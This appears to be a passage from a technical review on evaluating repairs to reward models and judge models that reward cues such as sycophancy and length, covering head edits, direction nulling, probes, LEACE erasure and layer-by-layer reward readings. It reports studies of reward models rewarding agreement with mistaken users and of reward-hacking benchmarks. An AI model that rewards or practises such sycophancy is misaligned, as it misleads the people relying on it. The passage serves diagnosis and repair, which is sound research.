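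An evaluator can do the same with reward models by training a fresh head on the original network and another on the repaired network, using the same data. If the two have similar cue gaps and accuracy, the original features were good enough to support the fix, but the repair may still have changed them. For example, the network trained with group DRO could have represented the backgrounds more weakly than the ordinary network and the birds no better, and a new last layer would have hidden the difference. Head exchange is more informative on this point because it uses the head that the repair produced.

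Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading features. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) offers the explanation that if one coordinate carries both useful and misleading information, a new last layer can only keep both or suppress both. It retrains the last layer together with the step that combines all positions of the image into one vector, because the two kinds of information are still in different positions before that step. The nearest equivalent in a reward model is the attention that collects information at the last token. Retraining that attention would be a routing change, which the split would count in the feature part.

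### Editing the head directly

HARVE changes a reward model's head without any training. For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four categories of flaw on which it did worst. In each category they took the training pairs in which the model had scored the flawed response above the good one, subtracted the good response's final representation from the flawed one's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

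w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit. For any direction v in that space, it follows that

w_new·v = (1 − α)(w·v)

Setting α to 1 removes the head's weight on these directions, and setting it above 1 reverses the sign of that weight. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited heads penalise what the original heads rewarded. For RM-Mistral-7B, where α is 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times the old bonus.

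On the targeted categories of RewardHackBench, the share of held-out pairs in which the good response scored higher rose by 15 to 36 points. The listed results for the eight models show an average rise of 24 points, but the paper's text gives 21.1. In the other categories, the share rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points, although the text reports a rise for all eight.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each reward model on the benchmark's 157 training pairs mixed with ordinary preference data, using LoRA on all linear layers and keeping the reward head frozen. Their study therefore compares repairing only the network with repairing only the head of the same model. For RM-Mistral-7B, the share on targeted categories was 67.9% originally, 84.5% after the better of two fine-tuning runs and 90.3% after the head edit. In the sycophancy categories, however, both fine-tuned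 versions reached more than 93%, compared with 87.6% for the edited head.

These results show that either kind of change can fix a large part of the same failure, but not that head repairs are generally stronger. The fine-tuning was light, with at most 942 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000005. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α, so the gains they report there are less independent.

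Liu and colleagues' way of choosing pairs is also unsuitable for diagnosis. They keep only pairs where the model scores the flawed response higher. For these pairs w·(h_flawed − h_good) is positive by definition, so the average difference must point partly along w. They report that the average cosine between the direction and w rose from −0.05 with all pairs to 0.24 with the selected ones, which they interpret as isolating what the model rewards. Some of that rise would appear even if the selected pairs had nothing else in common. The selection also left an average of about 9 of 20 pairs per category, and in some cases only 3. The improvement on held-out pairs is better evidence that the directions capture something real.

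### Removing a direction from the representation

Some methods leave the head alone and remove the cue from the vector it reads. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this for five reward models. They take the average final representation of responses with the cue, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replace each final representation h with

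h_null = h − α(p·h)p

They call this nulling, and set α to 1 in nearly all their experiments. It looks like a change to the features, but the reward it gives is

w·h_null = w·h − α(w·p)(p·h) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The right-hand side is the reward from the unchanged representation with an edited head, and the edit is HARVE's formula for a single direction. In the two-coordinate example with p = (0, 1), nulling changes the shift to (0.1, 0) and leaves a gap of 0.1. Setting the head to (1, 0) instead leaves the same gap. The two resulting models give identical rewards, but the split would give a feature part of −1.6 for the first and a head part of −1.6 for the second.

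The two edits are equivalent because Fein and colleagues edit the vector at the last real token, immediately before the head, and HARVE edits the head that reads this vector. If a direction were removed before the final normalisation or in an earlier layer, no head edit would match the removal exactly, because the later steps are not linear and could respond to it or even rebuild the cue. Readers should therefore check where a paper removes a feature from a reward model's representation, since a removal immediately before the head is a readout change.

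Nulling worked well for length bias. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a long version of the same correct answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a recent reward model, scored the correct answer above the wrong one 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was long. After nulling, the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. An older model based on DeBERTa had the opposite bias, with 49.5% for concise answers and 83.7% for long ones. Nulling brought these figures to 45.8% and 46.6%, showing that the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which its bias toward long answers had obscured.

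Length nulling hardly changed general accuracy on RewardBench 2, which averaged 70.1% before and 69.3% after. But nulling sometimes changed the scale of the rewards a great deal. When Fein and colleagues nulled a direction for expressions of uncertainty, the average reward difference between good and bad responses fell from 20.22 to 5.23 in one of the three Skywork models, though none of the three lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy. Raw cue gaps from before and after such an edit are therefore not comparable.

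### Why nulling failed for sycophancy

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to each question, in which the user suggests an answer. They built the direction from responses that agreed with the suggestion and responses that did not. They then measured faulty agreement, which is how often a wrong suggestion misled the model on questions it otherwise got right, and helpful agreement, which is how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer on questions it otherwise got wrong. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, nulling cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's helpful agreement from 78.0% to 19.6% but its faulty agreement only from 55.4% to 52.4%. On the mathematics problems, nulling raised faulty agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

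Some loss of helpful agreement was unavoidable, because a model that ignores the user's suggestion can't benefit from a correct one. But faulty agreement stayed surprisingly high, since without the suggestion's influence the model should have gone back to the answers it had ranked correctly. This suggests that the direction also carried information the model needed to judge correctness. Fein and colleagues similarly conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. Results varied between models. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, both rates fell steeply, faulty agreement from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%.

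More fundamentally, a linear head cannot penalise agreement with a wrong user without equally penalising agreement with a right one if both shift the final representation identically. If those shifts, d_wrong and d_right, are equal, then w′·d_right = w′·d_wrong for every possible head w′. Fein and colleagues tested how close the models come to this by training linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the final representation. The AUROC ranged from 0.491 to 0.771 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.837 to 1.000 for distinguishing long from concise answers.

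Those classifiers had to work across many questions, while a reward model only has to rank answers to the same question. A low AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the final representation lacks a usable difference, but it is a reason to compute the split separately for pairs where the user is right and pairs where the user is wrong. If the original shifts are nearly equal in the two sets, the head part will be nearly equal too. If the repaired model has then stopped rewarding agreement with mistaken users but still rewards it when the user is right, the difference must come from a change below the head.

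## Probes before and after the repair

The split counts encoding changes, routing changes and late cancellation all in the feature part. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to look for the cue inside the network, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether the cue is present. Probes take little computing to train, but their scores are easy to misread.

### Training and scoring

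The evaluator trains a separate probe for each layer and position of interest. When the cue is a phrase, the most useful positions are the last token of the phrase, whose vector can reflect the whole phrase, and the last token of the response. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so a probe trained on those vectors at the response's last token must score at chance if both versions have the same length and end with the same token. A higher score means there is an error in the code or the pairs.

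The standard probe is logistic regression. For an activation x it estimates

P(cue present) = σ(u·x + c)

Training fits the weights u and the constant c by minimising the average log loss plus a penalty λ‖u‖², which keeps the weights small. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred responses perfectly even if the labels were random. The evaluator sets λ separately for each model, using only the training data.

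All responses to one prompt should go on the same side of the train-test split. Agreeing sentences often repeat words from the prompt, so a probe trained on one response could classify another by those words. It also helps to keep some cue wordings out of training. If a probe trained on "I agree with you" also detects "you're quite right", it has probably learned something closer to agreement than to particular words.

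Accuracy alone hides too much. The evaluator should also save each response's score along the probe's direction, u·x/‖u‖. The *shift* is the difference between the mean scores with and without the cue, and the *spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. Dividing the shift by the spread gives d-prime, a standard measure of how well two groups separate. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, then with the best threshold

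accuracy = Φ(d-prime / 2)

AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. AUROC is the probability that a random response with the cue scores above a random response without it, so it doesn't depend on where the probe puts its threshold.

### When the scale changes

Suppose the cue shifts the original model's scores by 2, with a spread of 0.5. Two repairs both cut the shift to 0.25:

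| Model | Shift | Spread | d-prime | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Repair that weakens the cue | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| Repair that shrinks the whole direction | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

If a later layer or the head applies the same weight to this direction as before, the cue's contribution to the reward falls to an eighth in both repairs. The probe detects only one of them, because the other shrinks everything along the direction by the same factor and leaves the cue as easy to distinguish from the remaining variation as it was originally. After that repair, multiplying a single later weight by eight would restore the old bonus. The same rescaling can move a repair from the head part to the feature part of the split.

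The results should therefore report the shift and the spread separately, both measured along a direction of length 1 in each model. They should also include the average length of the activation vectors. Most transformers normalise a vector before each layer processes it, so if the shift and the whole vector have both halved in length, the next layer receives the cue as strongly as before.

### Carrying a probe from one model to the other

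Training a new probe on each model shows whether the cue is linearly decodable in that model. Applying the original model's probe unchanged to the repaired model is a stricter test, because it checks whether the cue still lies along the same direction. If this transfer fails, applying the repaired model's probe to the original model helps explain why.

If the fresh probe and the original's probe both succeed on the repaired model, with a similar shift, the repair left the cue as it was at that layer and position. At the phrase, this is evidence against an encoding change. At the response's last token, just before the last layers, it is also evidence against a routing change, so the remaining explanations are late cancellation and a head change. If both probes succeed even on the final representation, and the shift is unchanged in every direction that affects the head's output, only a head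 change remains. Probe success alone would not rule out late cancellation, which usually leaves the cue decodable there too, because the last layers need only remove the part of the shift along w.

Sometimes the fresh probe succeeds but the original's probe fails. The cue is then still present, but the probe's old direction no longer captures it. Take two coordinates that vary independently, each with a spread of 0.5. In one repair, the original cue shift is (2, 1) and the repaired shift is (0, 1), so the network has lost the stronger of two traces. In another, the shift goes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the cue has moved. The best linear probes would have these accuracies:

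| Repair | Original's probe on original | Fresh probe on repaired | Original's probe on repaired | Repaired model's probe on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger trace lost | 99% | 84% | 67% | 84% |
| Cue moved | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |

The reverse transfer distinguishes the two cases because it succeeds when the repaired model relies on a trace that the original already had and fails when the direction is new. These figures apply only if the evaluator resets the threshold after each transfer. With the original threshold, the 67% would fall to 54%, which is a reason to compare transfers by AUROC.

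If neither probe succeeds, the cue has probably become weaker at that position. If both fail at the last token but still succeed at the phrase, the cause is probably a routing change. If both also fail at the phrase, it is an encoding change. In the fourth pattern, the original model's probe succeeds and the fresh one fails, nearly always because the fresh probe had too little data or the wrong penalty.

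A drop in transfer matters only if it is larger than the drop for the reference model trained on unrelated data.

### A before-and-after study of language models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared models before and after fine-tuning in a similar way. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five language models on multiple-choice questions, using seven kinds of misleading prompt, such as one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Fine-tuning had mostly made the models more susceptible to these cues.

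Their direction is the average last-token activation on prompts where the model followed the cue, minus the average on prompts where it kept its correct answer. It therefore predicts whether a cue will change the answer, whereas an ordinary cue probe predicts whether the cue is present. A repaired model might lose the first signal and keep the second.

Four of the five pretrained models gave in at most 4% as often as their tuned versions, which left too few examples to fit a direction. Gupta and colleagues therefore labeled each prompt by whether it had changed the tuned model's answer, ran the pretrained model on exactly the same tokens, and used those labels to fit a new direction to the pretrained model's activations. Because the tuned model might give in on harder questions, they repeated the procedure on the same questions without the cue.

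Repaired reward models pose the same difficulty because the cue flips few of their rankings. An evaluator can label each pair by whether the cue flipped the original model's ranking, use those labels for both models, and run the cue-free versions of the pairs as a control.

For the four models other than Qwen-2.5, whose pretrained version gave in even more often than its tuned one, the average AUROC was:

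| Cue | Tuned model | Pretrained model | Pretrained model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The pretrained models rarely followed a suggestion, yet their activations already carried information about which suggestions would later work. For the other cues, fine-tuning seems to have created most of the signal. Gupta and colleagues describe the overall growth as three- to fivefold, but they use different baselines for the two scores, the cue-free control for the pretrained score and a random direction for the tuned one. Measured against 0.5 in both models, the signal for suggested answers less than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.33.

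For one of the models, OLMo-2, they also had checkpoints from the stages in between. The rate of giving in rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first stage of fine-tuning, and the direction after that stage already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final direction. An evaluator who saved a few checkpoints during a repair could check in the same way whether the probe's reading changes when the cue gap does.

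### What else the probe could be reading

A probe at the phrase can succeed by telling "agree" from whatever word replaced it, even if the network no longer builds a general feature for agreement. A classifier trained only on word counts, with the same training and test prompts, shows how much accuracy is possible from the words alone. If it reaches 98%, a probe that also reaches 98% at the phrase is weak evidence of a more abstract feature. The test on new wordings is then more informative, because word counts should do badly on it.

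Probes can also learn a task instead of reading the answer from the representation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

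| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was no better on the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Two versions of a reward model could differ in the same way, so each needs its own control.

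For a phrase cue, the evaluator can give every phrase in the data, cued or neutral, a fixed random label. This control works only if the same phrases occur in training and test data, because a probe cannot predict the random label of a phrase that was not in its training data. For cues such as length, position is the more likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position. One assigns random labels by position, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

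But a high control score isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on random tags for a method that had ranked as highly selective in its other tests, and questions the assumption that the representations themselves can't help with a random task. A vector that identifies the word makes the word's random tag easy to look up.

Quality is the hardest confound to remove from a probe for agreement. Suppose that agreeing responses in the probe's training data also tend to be better. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can then give weight to quality even when agreement alone gives 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If quality separates those few examples correctly, giving weight to it moves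 the boundary farther from them. Logistic regression without a penalty ends up at the same boundary on separable data.

Training on cue pairs removes most of this correlation. To check, the evaluator can apply the finished probe to quality pairs. If the probe's score changes nearly as much on those as on cue pairs, the probe isn't specific to the cue.

### Scores near the ceiling and near chance

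A repair could halve d-prime from 8 to 4 and lower the probe's accuracy only from 99.997% to 98%, a difference of about four or five errors in 200 test responses. Accuracy in early layers at the phrase will often be this close to 100% in both models. Shift and spread still show the change there, and so can a probe trained on far fewer examples or tested on subtler forms of the cue.

A probe that performs at chance is ambiguous too. The cue might be spread over many positions, as length is, or there might be too little data. The cue might also shift activations in opposite directions in different cases. If agreement with a correct user moves the scores by +1 and agreement with a mistaken user moves them by −1, the average shift is zero. A pooled linear probe then fails, although a separate probe for each case would succeed.

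A small nonlinear probe can detect some patterns that a linear probe misses, provided it is tested on the same control task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a check on models trained on artificial tasks. In one case, a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes didn't explain the low scores. A negative result like this applies only to the probes tried.

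### Present but unused

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. It proposes testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the representation, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The results showed that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property for its predictions.

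Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an apparently extreme case in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard that needed action, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of them (45%). Linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of up to 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

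That gap is an AUROC minus a detection rate, which are different quantities. It also depends on the keyword rules used to judge whether an answer had flagged a hazard. With refined rules, the detection rate rose to 73% and the gap fell to 25 points.

The probe score may also be inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case hazardous would be right 80% of the time without using any medical information. Probes on activations averaged over all tokens reached an AUROC of 0.964 even at the lowest layer, which suggests that wording alone supplied much of the signal. Across all 28 layers the score stayed between 0.954 and 0.982, too narrow a range to show at which layer the model detects a hazard.

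Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models use this information in their answers. Their best method added to Qwen's activations a vector pointing from missed hazards toward detected ones. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Raising individual hazard-related features, which they had extracted with a second network, changed no answers. In another model, built around labelled medical concepts, editing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but undid 25 of 47 correct detections, and editing random concepts did about as well.

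These failures fit the idea that a readable property may have little influence on the output, but they don't prove it, because the best vector pointed in a largely different direction from the one that separated hazardous from harmless cases (their cosine was only 0.50). *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* gives cleaner evidence because its edits used the probes' own directions. Probes on Gemma-3's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, yet edits there changed the model's behaviour less reliably than edits to a few attention heads.

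### Erasing the cue with LEACE

To test whether a reward model uses the cue at a given layer, the evaluator needs to remove the cue and little else. Early amnesic experiments used iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until new probes fail. This is risky because a probe for one property may also give weight to others correlated with it. If a probe for the cue gives weight to quality, deleting its direction damages information about quality too, and the evaluator may mistake the resulting drop in performance for evidence that the model used the cue. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who identified this weakness, the method destroyed more task information as the task and the unwanted property became more strongly correlated, and in the end left a classifier that guessed at random.

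*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. For a cue that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d]

μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and d is the cue direction, which is the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. The fraction estimates how much of the cue x contains, accounting for how the coordinates vary together. The formula subtracts that multiple of d from x, after which the activations with and without the cue have the same mean, μ.

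*LEACE* proves that the groups have equal means exactly when no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss such as the log loss. Both conditions are also equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with the label. Among all erasers that consist of a matrix and a constant, the LEACE eraser changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Nulling with the mean difference, as Fein and colleagues did, also equalises the means but generally changes the activations more.

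The guarantee has limits, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. It holds exactly for the data used to fit the eraser, but only approximately for new data. On the fitting data, a fully trained logistic probe gives every response the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction and the check proves nothing. Nonlinear probes may still recover the cue. Some linear scores may also rank cued responses above uncued ones more often than not, because two distributions with equal means can still differ.

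A probe can also still detect the cue within subgroups after erasure. He, Li and colleagues erased information about chest tubes from the representations of chest X-rays. Tubes were much more common among patients with a collapsed lung, and a probe could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when two properties are correlated, no eraser can make one linearly undetectable both overall and within each group while keeping the other linearly detectable. For a reward model, the evaluator should fit the eraser on cue pairs, in which the cue and quality are uncorrelated, and then probe good and bad responses separately.

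The evaluator has to erase the cue at an earlier layer and let the remaining layers run. The reward is linear in h, so erasing at the final representation, which equalizes the two means, makes the average cue gap zero in any model, repaired or not. Erasing only at the last token may not be enough, because attention in later layers can copy the cue back from the phrase. *LEACE* describes a remedy, concept scrubbing, which erases a property from the input to every layer. It fits the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, since each erasure changes what the next layer receives.

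In the language model LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left it at 0.69, and an older, cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24. The older method would therefore have made the model look much more dependent on parts of speech. Part of speech is also a far broader property than agreement, and the paper leaves narrower concepts to future work.

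Erasing a property from one layer at a time can show where it matters. In BERT, an older language model, erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes detect part of speech best at earlier layers. Earlier work using null-space projection found the largest effect at layer 6, but that method removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

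An evaluator can run the same erasure on the original and the repaired reward model and measure the cue gap and the quality gap each time, with random directions as a control. If the original's cue gap disappears and its quality gap remains, the original was using the cue at or after the layer where it was erased. In the repaired model, the cue gap is already near zero, and erasure will usually leave it there. This could be because later layers ignore the cue, or because of late cancellation, where they use the cue both to add the bonus and to offset it, so erasing the cue removes both effects. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to follow how the reward builds up from layer to layer.

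## Reading the reward layer by layer

To see how the reward builds up, the evaluator applies the reward head to the last token's vector after each layer, as if the network stopped there. If fine-tuning made the last layers cancel a cue, the cue's contribution to the reward rises before those layers offset it. If the contribution never rises, fine-tuning changed the cue's path through the network at an earlier layer.

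### From the logit lens to the reward lens

A language model normalises its last residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies these two steps to the vector after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

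LogitLens(x_ℓ) = N(x_ℓ) W_U

where x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, N is the final normalisation and W_U is the vocabulary matrix. The method can work because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from one layer to the next.

The reward lens puts the reward head in place of the vocabulary matrix and reads only the last token:

r_ℓ = w·N(x_ℓ) + b

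For a cue pair, the gap at layer ℓ is the difference between the two readings:

G_ℓ = w·[N(x_ℓ with the cue) − N(x_ℓ without it)]

At the last layer, G must equal the cue gap computed from the model's actual scores. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models that follow or ignore instructions to avoid a word, runs the equivalent check on every prompt.

In Llama-style models, N divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, s, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The library *reward-lens* skips this step at intermediate layers and reads w·x_ℓ + b. Its paper reports that the choice hardly affects the depth at which a preference forms. Applying N is safer for a before-and-after comparison, because fine-tuning may change the length of the vectors. But a normalised curve can fall even when nothing opposes the cue. If the cue contributes 10 before the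 division at both layer 28 and layer 30, but unrelated additions raise s from 5 to 10, the gap falls from 2 to 1.

### Splitting the reward among blocks

*Component attribution* avoids this problem by using the final value of s throughout. The last residual-stream vector is the sum of the token's starting vector x₀ and everything the attention blocks (a_ℓ) and MLP blocks (m_ℓ) add at that position. If ŵ is the head with the gains multiplied in, then

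r = b + (1/s) [ ŵ·x₀ + Σ_ℓ (ŵ·a_ℓ + ŵ·m_ℓ) ]

A 32-layer model has 65 such terms. Subtracting each term's value for the uncued version from its value for the cued version divides the cue gap exactly among the blocks. The *reward-lens* paper presents a similar formula with the normalisation absorbed into w, but a single fixed vector can't make this exact because s differs between responses.

If a positive term in the original shrinks after the repair, its block now adds less reward for the cue. If the term stays the same but a new negative term appears elsewhere, that indicates late cancellation. Negative terms also occur without any repair, so the comparison with the original is necessary. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes components of a small language model that erase what earlier components wrote to the residual stream.

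### Judge models

For a judge model, the reward head is replaced by v, the difference between the output weights of "A" and "B". The reading v·N(x_ℓ) is then the score difference between the two verdicts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reads two-label answers from open models this way and notes that the formula is exact, apart from rounding, only if each label is a single token. The evaluator runs each cue pair in both orders to remove any preference for the response shown first. The cue gap is half the difference between the reading with the cued version as "A" and the reading with it as "B".

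The judge also has to give its verdict at the position where the evaluator reads it. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Across the 924 pairs where a judge did this, forced first-token readings mostly reflected the order of the responses. Swapping the two responses changed the reading 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write its answer first.

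Judges that write out their reasoning pose a different problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the written reasoning already settles the verdict before the judge gives it, so the verdict token only copies an earlier decision. A layer-by-layer reading at that token would show only how the model copies the verdict.

### Comparing the two models

The evaluator runs the cue pairs through both models, saves the last token's vector after every layer, and computes the gap at each layer with both heads. This swaps the heads at every layer rather than only at the final representation.

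In a 32-layer model with an original gap of 3, the readings might look like this:

| Repair | Head used | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 29 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | original | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Encoding change | original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Routing change | original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Late cancellation | original | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Head change | original | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
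| Head change | repaired | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

An encoding change and a routing change give the same curve, because the lens reads only the last token and in both cases less of the cue reaches it. A probe at the phrase can distinguish them, but applying the lens there doesn't help, because training never uses the head's output at that position. After a head change, the repaired head may still give small gaps at intermediate layers, because training fitted it only to the final representation.

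The curves diverge at the first layer where the difference between them leaves the range found for models trained on unrelated data and stays outside it at every later layer. If the difference didn't have to stay outside the range, a chance crossing at one of 32 layers could be mistaken for the start of the repair. The evaluator should also plot these curves for the quality pairs. If the quality gap diverges from its original curve at the same layer and by the same proportion, the change isn't specific to the cue.

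*Semantic Gravity Wells* found a curve that looks like late cancellation in a 28-layer language model. When the model followed an instruction not to use a word, the word's probability under the logit lens peaked around layer 25 and then fell, whereas it kept rising when the model didn't follow the instruction.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in models that nobody had asked to suppress anything. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, although the early and middle layers contained information about the letters. They attribute much of the failure to the last two MLP blocks, and sometimes the last attention heads, which lowered the score of the correct answer. They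 took readings before the attention block and again before the MLP block in each layer, so they could assign a fall to one block. A repaired reward model needs these finer readings if the whole rise and fall happens in the last few layers.

### The reward-lens study

The *reward-lens* paper applies these tools to two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The study compares preferred with rejected responses, so it shows where overall preference appears but not where any particular cue does.

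The main measure is the fraction of the network's depth at which the lens difference between the two responses first reaches half its final value. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this fraction over pairs, and the average size of the final difference in each model's own units.

| Pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
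| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, preference becomes visible only in about the last three layers. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier and at more variable depths, which the paper attributes to the model's design. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. But the library uses the plain average of the 19 objective vectors, which isn't the direction the model uses for any given prompt, so part of the difference between the two models may come from how the library measures ArmoRM's preference.

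The measure may explain more of the variation in these depths. When the final difference is small, a random fluctuation in the middle of the network can easily reach half that value. ArmoRM's correctness pairs have the smallest final difference, the earliest mean depth and the widest spread. This is a serious problem for a repaired model, whose final cue gap is near zero by design. The evaluator should therefore compare whole curves rather than these depths.

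Component attribution also ranked the last MLP block among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three main categories, in both models. In Skywork, the top contributors were nearly the same for every category, with an average overlap of 0.88 (1 means identical). A change in the last MLP block's contribution is therefore weak evidence about the cue unless the quality pairs show no similar change.

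The paper then tested whether the blocks with large contributions are also causally important. It patched each of the 64 blocks, replacing its output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, and measured how much the reward changed. A block's contribution did not predict the effect of patching it. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

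| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Each of these six correlations comes from a single preference pair. The three that are significant at the 5% level are all negative, but each test's sample is the 64 blocks of one pair, so it can't show whether another pair would give a similar result.

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53). The paper's explanation is that parallel paths can make up for a missing late block, while nothing downstream can replace an early one. Disruption probably adds to the early effects, because swapping an early block's output mixes two texts that have different words at the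 same positions. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average difference between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses, which is too large to come from transferring an ordinary preference. Using cue pairs with matching tokens would reduce this disruption.

The study also measured how closely six concept directions align with Skywork's head. Agreement had the highest cosine, 0.340. Confidence (0.261) and hedging (0.245) were also both positive, even though they are near opposites, so the directions may share something more general than the concepts they are named after. A positive projection onto w is therefore weak evidence that a model rewards the named concept.

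### An early fix can look late

Suppose a repair stops the early layers from building the agreement feature. In the original model, that feature stays at the phrase until attention copies it to the last token. There it may be orthogonal to w until the MLP blocks in the last three layers convert it into reward. Before those layers, the lens gives a gap near zero for both models, so the curves diverge only in the last three layers, as they would if the repair had changed only those MLP blocks. Component attribution can't separate the two cases either, because a late block adds less for the cue whether its own weights have changed or the feature no longer reaches it.

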